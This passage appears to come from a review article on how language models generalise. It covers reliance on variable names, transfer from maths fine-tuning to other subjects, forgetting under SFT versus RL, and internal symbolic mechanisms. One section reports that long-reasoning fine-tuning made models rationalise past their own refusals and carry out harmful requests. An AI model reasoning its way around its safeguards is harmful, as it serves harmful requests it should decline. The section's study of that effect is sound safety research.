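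A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was no less sensitive to names. On a sample of 100 problems, its score fell by 3.5 points with helpful names, 4.7 with unrelated ones, 8.1 with misleading ones and 11.8 with garbled ones. Only the last drop is statistically significant, so the sample is too small to show that this model is more sensitive than the others. Drops can be larger on easier problems. On 159 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, the small model GPT-4.1-nano lost 21.4 points with garbled names.

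### Causal questions without familiar words

The drops are larger in *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026), but the tests are harder to interpret. The main benchmark, CLadder, consists of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, with the relevant probabilities supplied. In one example, an alarm rings with probability 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The renamed version replaces the variable names with placeholders such as $X_1$ and $X_2$. Two other benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, contain multiple-choice questions about everyday causes and consequences. In these, Yu and Zhou replaced every noun.

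The table gives accuracy before and after the change. The CLadder figures are for questions about the effect of an intervention, where the drop was largest.

| Models | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3.8B to 14B | 61.8% → 54.2% | 74.8% → 47.8% | 68.3% → 57.2% |
| Large, 70B and above | 64.2% → 57.5% | 91.6% → 62.0% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to every question. The large models include Llama-4-Maverick, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3-Max, one of the newest, lost 5.0 points on CLadder, 22.8 on CRASS and 18.4 on e-CARE, so the effect persists even in a larger, more recently trained model.

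The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are poor evidence about reasoning, because replacing the nouns removes knowledge that the answers depend on, and the questions don't supply the missing meanings. A reader can predict that a dropped glass will break, but can't predict what will happen to a dropped $X_2$.

CLadder comes closer to a fair test because it supplies the probabilities. When the familiar words were renamed, accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, but rose by 8.8 on questions about water. Models probably have strong expectations about vaccines and smoking from their training text, and may have relied on these instead of the probabilities.

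However, some of the renamed questions seem faulty. In one example from the paper, "drink coffee" stays unchanged in the probabilities, while "drinking coffee" in the question becomes "$X_2$ coffee". In another, the original asks about the chance of freckles, but the renamed version asks about the symbol that replaced "treatment". Yu and Zhou acknowledge some ungrammatical phrases and argue that these can't explain the overall pattern. But if errors like the second are common, the drop is partly due to faulty questions.

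The scores were also low to begin with. The small models scored only 50.8% on CLadder's yes-or-no questions about observed probabilities, where guessing gives 50% and renaming made no difference. They also showed almost no gap on CLadder's questions that use invented words as names. Yu and Zhou take this as confirmation that familiar words cause the gap. The result fits that explanation, but the models either scored near chance on these questions or gave nearly the same answer every time, so renaming could not have lowered their accuracy much.

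The main results also come from models that had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. These drops are smaller than the averages for the large models, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Examples in the prompt helped one small model even more. With five worked questions, Qwen2.5-14B answered 72.2% of renamed CLadder questions correctly, compared with 58.4% without them, so it could handle the placeholders much better than its immediate answers suggested.

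### Missing and misleading names in code

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change what it does, so code is well suited to separating the effect of losing a helpful name from the effect of a misleading one. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared original programs with anonymous versions, which use names like `func0` and `var1`, and misleading versions, which take their names from an unrelated program. In one test, the model was given a program and had to choose between a correct description of it and a description of the program that supplied the misleading names.

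| Model | Original names | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Removing the names barely lowered the scores of three of the four models, but names that suggested another program lowered them by 20 to 25 points. Like the fake-environment test, this experiment shows what the model followed when it answered incorrectly, because the only wrong option was the one the names suggested.

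Replacing names with anonymous ones did lower accuracy, by 5 to 11 points, when the models had to judge whether a single description matched a program. Nearly all the extra mistakes were rejections of correct descriptions, so the models may have relied on names to recognize a match. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 17 to 23 points.

In a third test, the models had to complete short Python functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 86.2% correctly with the original names, 89.4% with anonymous names and 57.5% with misleading ones. One function began by computing the mean of a list and was supposed to return the mean absolute deviation. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly when it was called `func0`, but wrote code to count even and odd numbers when it was called `even_odd_count`.

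These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at noticing that a name contradicts the code.

### When using a name is reasonable

Programmers choose names to describe what their code does, so a model that uses those names isn't necessarily making a mistake. Shen and colleagues also make this point, citing research showing that descriptive names help human programmers find errors and that misleading clues can give them a false first impression.

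How much a name should count depends on what the rest of the problem establishes. Let $s$ be the structure of a problem, $n$ its names and $y$ a possible answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid s, n) \propto p(n \mid y, s)\, p(y \mid s)$$

Names can't change the answer when the structure determines it, because $p(y \mid s)$ is already 0 or 1. If the structure leaves several answers possible, an informative name should affect the choice, so some loss in performance is reasonable when the name is removed. A reader with no reason to distrust names will also sometimes be misled by a false one.

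The function that began by computing a mean is an example. Many functions could start with that line, so the name was legitimate evidence about the rest. Models also have to work out what the structure implies, and it is reasonable for a model that reads code poorly to give more weight to names. Its dependence on them may result from weak reasoning about structure rather than being a separate fault.

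Shen and colleagues asked three models to name the types, such as number or list, of 317 variables chosen because the surrounding code made their types clear. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the differences from the original was statistically significant. So models don't always rely on names, at least when the code provides simple evidence nearby.

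The test in which models choose between two descriptions gives the strongest evidence that they give names too much weight. Three models chose the right description almost every time without helpful names, so the remaining evidence was enough for them to choose correctly. They still often chose the wrong description when the names were misleading. However, the remaining evidence was not all structure, because the names of outside functions stayed the same in every version.

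Summarising code is a much weaker test. Shen and colleagues scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a reference description. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.75 on the original programs and 14.97 with anonymous names. It scored 15.04 when the researchers shuffled all the words and symbols of the original programs. A summary can evidently earn a fair score by mentioning the right topic, and the names reveal the topic even when the program no longer makes sense.

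### Keywords before and after SFT

Two studies test the same models before and after SFT, and both found that the weakness was present before SFT. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models check a theorem's conditions before using it. Pythagoras's theorem applies only to triangles with a right angle. The models were asked whether it applied to triangles with various angles, and the question sometimes included the words "right angle" when the triangle had none. The added words strongly pushed models towards applying the theorem, as measured by the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no".

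Peng and colleagues describe the effect of SFT more specifically for a second geometry test. A circle has centre $O$ and diameter $AC$, the point $B$ lies on the circle, and the line $AP$ touches the circle at $A$, so the angles $OAP$ and $ABC$ are right angles. The base models already relied too much on words such as "tangent" and "circle", and often treated the wrong angles as right angles. SFT on ordinary problems and solutions made this worse. They present the results as plots, without a single number for the size of the change.

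The proposed remedy, Theorem-SFT, trains the model on statements of theorems instead of solved problems. Each example gives the conditions under which a theorem holds, the role of each object in it, worked applications, and a counterexample in which a condition fails. Other examples chain several theorems together. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.6% before training, 23.4% after ordinary SFT and 39.4% after Theorem-SFT. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 40.6%, 44.4% and 55.0%.

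These are large gains, but they don't show that the model now checks a theorem's conditions. Ordinary SFT made the Llama model worse even on new problems from the same source as its training data, so poor transfer wasn't its only problem. In the answers printed in the paper, the ordinary SFT model usually writes shorter solutions than the base model and skips steps. Theorem-SFT may have helped partly by avoiding this change of style.

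The theorems are also of doubtful quality. One training example places a point $D$ on side $BC$ of a triangle and says that $BD$ bisects the angle at $B$. This is impossible, because $BD$ lies along one side of that angle. The example then derives a false formula for another angle. In a solution that the paper presents as a success, the model writes a wrong polynomial but reaches the correct roots by factoring it as if it were the right one. If many of the training examples have such flaws, the improvement may come more from the form of the training text than from its content.

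### New numbers in old problems

Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, changed the numbers in word problems instead of the names. If a model writes its solution as a program and a computer does the arithmetic, the program should be essentially the same for every variant, because the method of solution doesn't change.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both already trained to follow instructions, were fine-tuned on Python solutions to school word problems from GSM8K. One version of the training data kept the original wording, while the masked version replaced names and numbers with variables such as `alice_books`. The results for Llama were as follows.

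| Test set | Training | Original problems | Variants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Before fine-tuning | 83.6% | 69.2% | 14.4 |
| GSM8K | Original wording | 88.2% | 74.6% | 13.7 |
| GSM8K | Masked | 88.2% | 74.6% | 13.7 |
| MATH | Before fine-tuning | 82.5% | 61.6% | 20.9 |
| MATH | Original wording | 79.9% | 60.6% | 19.3 |
| MATH | Masked | 81.3% | 59.9% | 21.5 |

The gap on GSM8K existed before SFT, and SFT barely narrowed it. Masking the names and numbers did not change the gap, which counts against the idea that the wording of the training problems made it persist.

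The model became more consistent after fine-tuning. The number of GSM8K problems that it solved in the original form but got wrong in at least one variant fell from 431 to about 213. The number that it got wrong in the original form but solved in at least one variant fell from 167 to 87. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models "learn to fail the same way". This conclusion is incomplete, because accuracy also rose by 4.6 points on the original problems and 5.4 on the variants. The whole improvement carried over to new numbers, as we would expect if the model had learned better templates for these problems.

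The training improved how the model wrote programs for one kind of problem, but the improvement did not extend much further. On MATH, accuracy fell slightly on both the original problems and the variants. When the fine-tuned Llama model worked through GSM8K problems in written steps instead of writing a program, it still solved the original but failed at least one variant for about 585 problems, compared with 611 before fine-tuning.

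Much stronger models have similar gaps without this fine-tuning. With written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 97.3% to 72.6% on GSM8K, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp fell from 97.0% to 73.8%. These figures overstate the weakness because about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants have wrong reference answers, so even a perfect solver would seem to lose about that many points. Zhou and colleagues say that removing the faulty variants changes the gaps only modestly, but with errors this common, the exact size of a gap is uncertain.

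### Training on anonymous names

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model to summarise code, giving each copy code with different names, and scored the summaries with the same word-overlap measure as before. The experiment doesn't include the models' scores before fine-tuning, but any difference between the copies must come from fine-tuning because they started out identical.

CodeT5, a small model for code, scored 22.6 with original names and 11.7 with misleading names after ordinary fine-tuning. A copy trained on anonymous names scored 20.9 and 15.0. The gap fell from 11.0 points to 5.9, although the training data contained no misleading names. Two other models showed a similar reduction. Training on a mixture of original and anonymous code lowered the score on ordinary programs less, but it closed much less of the gap.

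The names used in fine-tuning therefore affect how much a model later relies on names. About half the gap remained even after training on anonymous names. Some of the remaining gap may come from pretraining, but some probably arises because the test gives higher scores to summaries that use the same words as the program.

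## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Developers usually want training to transfer to tasks that differ by much more than names. They train a model on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and hope it will also improve at programming, science or everyday requests. Because so much changes between subjects, a good score is strong evidence of transfer, but a bad score could have several causes.

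### More than 20 models tuned for reasoning

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that did well in mathematics. They sorted the tests into three groups: mathematics; other reasoning, such as programming, graduate-level science and planning; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following formatting instructions.

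They scored transfer with an index. For each test $b$ in a group $g$, they expressed the gain over the base model as a fraction of the base model's score $R_b^{\text{base}}$. They averaged these fractions over the group, then divided by the same average for mathematics:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

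If a model's scores in mathematics double on average, and its scores in another group rise by 30%, its index for that group is 30. A negative index means the model improved in mathematics and got worse in the other group.

The main comparison covers nine models trained with SFT and five trained with RL. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while four of the five RL models had a positive one. But on other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index. Huan and colleagues write that most of the models fail to transfer their gains, but the SFT models failed to do so mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

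The choice of starting models also favours RL in the survey. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, whereas all five RL models started from models without that training, so the SFT models had more to lose. Despite this difference, one pair of models with 32 billion parameters scored almost the same. LIMO-32B, trained with SFT, had an index of 16.8 for other reasoning and −6.7 for the remaining tasks, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with RL, had 15.8 and −6.8.

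### The same problems with SFT and RL

For a fairer comparison, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions for SFT, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. One copy learned from solutions with long written thinking, and another from short solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off. The third copy trained with RL and received a reward for each correct final answer. The percentages on most of the tests were as follows.

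| Test | Before training | SFT, long thinking | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (questions about planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
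| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

SFT on long thinking came within a few points of RL on these two mathematics tests, but it lowered scores in programming and instruction following, while RL raised both. The symbol hypothesis alone doesn't predict these drops. If a model's new skill depends on mathematical notation, that skill shouldn't help in other subjects, and scores there should stay roughly the same. A score below the base model's means that training also damaged or overrode something the model could already do.

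The transfer index is less informative here than the scores, which show an advantage for RL on other reasoning. The index hides that advantage because the base model got only 10.7% on ACPBench, which inflates the relative gain from any rise there. Calculated from the paper's scores, the index for other reasoning is about 86 for SFT with long thinking and 84 for RL, although the paper prints 68.6 and 79.6. Without ACPBench, the figures would be about −1 and 15.

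Dividing by the gain in mathematics also distorts the index when that gain is small. On tasks that need little reasoning, the copy trained on short solutions kept a higher average (29.0%) than the copy trained on long thinking (21.1%). Yet the short-solution copy's index was far worse, at −250.2 against −41.2, because it had barely improved in mathematics.

The two methods also differed in how many solutions the models learned from. The RL model tried each problem 16 times whenever it came up, while the SFT model went through a fixed set of solutions one and a half times. When Hou and colleagues removed a similar difference, RL lost most of its advantage.

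### Drift in answers and representations

Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy had moved from the base model. They gave the models the same questions, recorded the activity in every layer, and reduced it to its two main directions of variation. They then measured the distance between the average positions before and after training.

On mathematics, RL shifted the model least, by 8.5, compared with 19.2 for SFT with long thinking and 21.4 for SFT with short solutions. However, the size of the shift doesn't explain the scores on tasks that need little reasoning. On those tasks, RL and SFT with long thinking shifted the model by almost the same amount (36.9 and 38.2), but RL raised the average score from 45.7% to 53.2% and SFT with long thinking lowered it to 21.1%. SFT with short solutions shifted the model about three times as far (113.7) but lowered the score less. The measure may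 miss the changes that matter because it uses only two dimensions out of thousands.

Changes in the models' output distinguish the methods more clearly. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the possible outputs. For a base model $\pi_0$ and a fine-tuned model $\pi$, one version of it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

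On MATH-500, Huan and colleagues found a divergence from the base model of 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after SFT on short solutions. On IFEval, which has little to do with mathematics, the divergences were 0.019 and 0.283. For scale, if the base model gives two answers equal probability, the divergence is about 0.02 when the fine-tuned model splits them 60 to 40 and about 0.51 when it splits them 90 to 10.

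They also had each fine-tuned model write an answer, then compared how highly that model and the base model ranked each token. A token's rank differed between the two models by an average of 0.98 places after RL and 10.6 places after SFT on short solutions.

The drift is visible in the answers to one of their prompts, a request for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, with a title in double angular brackets. In the RL model's answer, 14 tokens had changed rank, including the brackets. In an SFT model's answer, 158 had changed, and many were words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The SFT model reasoned about the email as if it were a hard problem. Some of the difference comes from length, since a longer answer has more tokens that can change rank.

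This kind of drift can harm performance in a new subject even when the model doesn't depend on particular symbols. A resignation email contains no unfamiliar notation, and a request for one means the same before and after training, but training has changed how the model responds to requests in general. Renaming the variables in the mathematics problems would not prevent this if the solutions kept the same style.

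### Why training on a model's own answers preserves more

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether drift predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, so they could compare SFT and RL models that had learned the task equally well. They then tested the language models on unrelated abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and programming.

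As the RL models got better at the new task, their scores on the old ones hardly changed. The SFT models also improved on the new task, but they got worse at the old tasks, most sharply when they learned mathematics. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. Other candidates, such as the size of the parameter changes, predicted forgetting less consistently.

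Running enough large models to test this properly would have cost too much, so the researchers also trained a simple network to recognise pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothing it lost.

In this task, many sets of labels are equally correct, but some require the network to change more than others. A network that already tends to label a picture of a 4 as "4" needs little adjustment to learn that label. If the training labels call that picture "0", the network has to change more to reach the same accuracy. RL rewards any even label, so the network can keep the one it already tends to give, whereas SFT trains it to give whatever label the dataset contains.

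When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, SFT and RL fell on the same curve, which explained 96% of the variation. They also worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. SFT therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL, because the amount depends on the answers used for training.

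In the language models, the curve explained 71% of the variation. This is a strong relationship, but other causes may account for the rest, and these models had only three billion parameters. The result also concerns abilities that a model already had, so it can explain why a score falls below the base model's, but not why a newly learned skill fails to transfer to other subjects.

RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain its smaller drift. It trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods to separate these features. The two methods that used the model's own answers preserved more old knowledge and changed the model less, so the researchers attribute the advantage to the source of the answers rather than to learning from mistakes.

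The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* similarly concludes that training on the model's own outputs is the key to transfer across subjects, whether the training is supervised or uses RL. For supervised training, a developer can sample several solutions from the model, keep the correct ones and use them for SFT. The model already gives most of the tokens in those solutions a high probability, so training on them changes it less than training on a teacher's solutions would.

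If this is right, the slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises is mistaken about which feature of RL helps models generalise. Training on the model's own answers isn't sufficient for transfer, though, because in the scheduling experiments, skill learned this way on graphs did not reliably transfer to English.

### One pass through the data or eight

Ren and colleagues suspected that Huan and colleagues had stopped SFT too early, after one and a half passes through the data. To test this, they trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass, they largely reproduced the weak transfer. The AIME score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but the science score rose only from 41.8% to 44.6%, and the instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a learning rate one-fifth as high, the programming score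 also fell, and the instruction-following score dropped to 40.5%.

They then trained the model for eight passes of 80 steps each, testing it along the way. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last column shows the length of the answers to the science questions.

| Training steps | MATH-500 | Programming | Science | Following instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
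| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

The model got much worse within a quarter of a pass through the training data, and its abilities then recovered at different speeds. Mathematics was well above its starting level by step 40, while instruction following took about four passes to return to its starting level, so the low instruction-following score after one pass was misleading.

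The length of the model's responses suggests why the scores fell. At step 20, it wrote an average of 28,300 tokens per response to the instruction-following prompts, close to the limit of 32,768. Many of its answers must have run into the limit before finishing, because it had learned to start thinking at length but not how to stop. At step 40, it derived an equation too complicated to solve for one geometry problem, recognised several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. At step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, found the mistake by solving the problem another way, and corrected it.

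The low point therefore probably reflects unfinished answers more than lost knowledge. Longer answers alone don't explain the later gains, since the model did worst when its answers were longest and improved as they got shorter. But its final science answers were still about nine times as long as the base model's, so extra written reasoning may account for part of the improvement.

Repeating examples helped more than showing the model new ones. The model scored 59.9% in science after eight passes through 2,500 problems, but 46.8% after one pass through 20,000, with 640 training steps and the same small batches in both cases. If repetition mainly made the model memorise particular solutions, we would expect the opposite. But too much training eventually lowered scores broadly, even in mathematics, when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes.

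Granite-4.1-8B, a model from another developer, showed a similar pattern but recovered only partly. Its programming score rose from 7.8% to 43.8%, while its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 26.5%, then rose to 42.3% by the end of training. Longer training therefore doesn't always fully restore what a model loses at the start.

These results are hard to combine with those in *RL's Razor*. We might expect eight passes to move a model further from its starting point than one, and so to cause more forgetting. Ren and colleagues tracked scores and behaviour rather than KL divergence, so we don't know how far their model moved. Shenfeld and colleagues also started with a small model that could already follow instructions, while Ren and colleagues started with a larger one that had more to gain from learning how to answer.

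Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on the same problems, matching the batch size and number of updates. SFT did better than RL on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better overall, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to reward design. But the ranking in Huan and colleagues' experiment clearly depends on how each method is used.

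### Which parts of a solution carry over

Ren and colleagues next changed the training data but kept the eight passes. In one version, they removed the thinking from the mathematics solutions, leaving only the final explanation. In another, they replaced the solutions with human-written ones, which were usually short and sometimes skipped steps. They also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. To reach 40 from 3, 7 and 10, a player might try 3 × 10 + 7, get 37, go back, and find (7 − 3) × 10. A separate experiment used programming problems.

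| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long thinking | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same problems, thinking removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Same problems, human solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long thinking | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
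| Programming, long thinking | 60.3% | 66.9% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

The base model's science score is 44.1% in this comparison and 41.8% elsewhere in the paper. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

The three mathematics datasets contain the same problems, with the same names and notation, but models trained on them score anywhere from 20.4% to 55.1% on programming. The notation of the problems therefore can't by itself determine whether SFT transfers, and the solutions matter a great deal.

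Ren and colleagues attribute the poor results with human solutions to the quality of those solutions. Drift could also explain the results, because a model from the same family wrote the other solutions, so their style was probably closer to what Qwen3-14B would have written. InternLM2.5-20B, from a different family, also got worse at programming after training on human solutions, falling from 17.6% to 3.9%. Family resemblance is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but language models may still find it easier to learn from any model's text than from human writing.

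Countdown provides the best evidence that a procedure can carry over to other subjects. The game needs only simple arithmetic, yet training on it improved the 14-billion-parameter model's performance in science and programming. It also improved performance in competition mathematics far more than training on short solutions to real mathematics problems did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as breaking a problem down, going back after a failed attempt and checking the result.

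In a separate analysis of the mathematics training, they counted phrases linked to these habits in the model's programming and science answers. As scores recovered, correct answers contained more checking, and later answers contained less aimless exploration. The counts come from matching fixed phrases, so they may include sentences that sound like checks but aren't.

After training on programming, the model scored 60.3% on AIME, only 5.7 points below its score after training on mathematics. It can't have learned that much competition mathematics from programming solutions. It probably learned most of it during pretraining, and fine-tuning taught the model to apply it. This would explain why transfer can be so broad and why it depends so heavily on the base model.

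The earlier results with corrupted examples and wrong answers to knights-and-knaves puzzles suggest that incorrect solutions can still help train a model. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which Ren and colleagues cite, argues that the distribution the solutions come from can matter more than their correctness. This fits the evidence on drift, since a wrong solution in a familiar style may change a model less than a correct one in an unfamiliar style.

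Correct solutions also differ in how well they transfer. According to Ren and colleagues, a 2026 study of reasoning patterns by Li, Xi and colleagues found that training on solutions with many branches can lead a model to explore inefficiently, while solutions that converge on an answer transfer better. The structure of a solution, meaning its sequence of attempts, checks and changes of direction, can therefore help or harm regardless of whether the final answer is right. This structure is different from the relations in a problem that determine the answer, and a model can learn to check its work without learning to find those relations.

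### Small models copy the length

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same mathematics data, and the effects differed greatly by size. The 4B and 8B models recovered after the early fall but gained less than the 14B model. The 1.7B model gave long-winded answers and did not improve, which suggests that it had learned what extended reasoning looks like but not how to use it.

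Size isn't the only factor. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than any of these models, but its base version was weaker at reasoning than Qwen3-14B. Training on Countdown raised its programming score from 17.6% to 22.1%, but its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Perhaps a habit of trying alternatives helps only when the model knows enough to produce some good ones.

*Through the Valley* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with different amounts of data, according to Ren and colleagues. Training on a small set of long solutions made the models' answers longer and less accurate, but training on a larger set allowed the models to recover, especially the bigger ones. The study tested only mathematics, so it supports the account of how models learn to reason at length more than the claim about transfer across subjects.

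The planning model that failed on Rover and Briefcase was as small as the 1.7B model here, and it learned from plans without written reasoning. Both facts are reasons not to treat its failure as typical of SFT, although a larger model trained on worked reasoning might also fail to plan in new domains.

### Transfer can make a model less safe

Training on long mathematical solutions also made models more likely to carry out harmful requests. Ren and colleagues used 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers, counting an attack as successful if the answer fully carried out the request. Success rates rose considerably for all three models they tested, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B. Training on the same problems without the thinking caused a much smaller increase.

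The base models often gave short refusals. After training on long solutions, a model might begin with a warning, then write in its thinking that the request could serve educational purposes, and finally provide the harmful details. Ren and colleagues detected such self-justification in 67.3% of answers from the 14B model trained on long thinking, compared with 31.0% after training without thinking and 6.3% before training. They suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, including its own refusal.

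If so, the loss of safety is a case of transfer, since the mathematics problems had no words or notation in common with the harmful requests. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than that for the loss. The detector flags thinking that contains more than two telltale phrases, and longer thinking is more likely to contain that many. Self-justification and successful attacks rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.979, but many things change together while a model trains.

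### When a low score isn't poor reasoning

Some of the largest failures in this literature may come from how researchers collect answers. In HaluEval, models answer yes or no to whether a text contains invented information, so guessing would get about half the questions right. The SFT models that Huan and colleagues trained scored only 2.3% and 3.3%, probably because most of their answers were in a form that the scoring program couldn't use.

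Ren and colleagues got 76.0% on a sample from the same test after one pass of similar training on the same base model. The two teams used different data and settings, but a difference of more than 70 points suggests that they also scored answers differently. For several other tests, including instruction following, Ren and colleagues deleted the thinking before scoring the final answer. A program that also scored the thinking would find many violations in an answer that a user might consider fine.

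Large gains can be misleading for the same reason. Gemma3-27B scored 8.2% on the science questions before training and 50.3% afterwards. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. At least part of the improvement must come from learning to give a usable answer, which isn't meaningful transfer of mathematical reasoning. Qwen3-14B's scores are better evidence because it started well above chance.

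Tests in another subject can still provide strong evidence against one version of the symbol hypothesis, that fine-tuned skill always stays attached to the notation of the training problems. If that were true, training on Countdown could not have improved answers about science, and training on programming could not have brought a model to 60.3% on AIME. Failure is much harder to interpret. A model that gets worse at programming after mathematics training may depend on mathematical notation, or it may have drifted, had its training stopped too soon, or run out of space before writing its program. None of these experiments held a programming or science problem fixed and changed only its names, so we can't tell from their scores how much symbols contributed.

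## Evidence from inside the model and from theory

A test score measures how often a model is right but not how it finds its answers. Researchers can investigate this by finding a part of the network that represents a variable regardless of its name, changing that part, and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. For example, if a model represents "the item that comes first in the pattern" separately from the word in that place, changing this representation should make the model choose a different, predictable word.

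### Variables inside pretrained models

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for such representations with a simple task. The model sees two examples of a pattern and has to complete a third. For the pattern ABA, the prompt might be `iac ilege iac`, `ptest yi ptest`, `ks ixe`, and the answer is `ks`. In the pattern ABB, the third item repeats the second. The items are random tokens, so associations between words don't help. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right.

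A language model processes text in layers, which contain attention heads, small components that move information from one position in the text to another. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head solve the task in turn:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last item of each example with the items before it and represent it as an A or a B. They mainly record where the matching item was, not which token it was.
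2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, continue the pattern over these variables. If both examples ended in A, the next item should also be an A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that fills the role of A in the unfinished example, here `ks`, and make it the output.

To test this, the researchers used pairs of prompts. The prompt above would be paired with `ilege iac iac`, `yi ptest ptest`, `ixe ks`, which follows ABB and also has the answer `ks`. Each complete example ends in the same token as before, but that token is now a B. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt and replaced the output of selected heads with their output on the second. If those heads carried only the token's identity, the answer should stay the same. If they carried its role, the model should complete the first prompt as ABB and answer `ixe`, which is wrong for both prompts.

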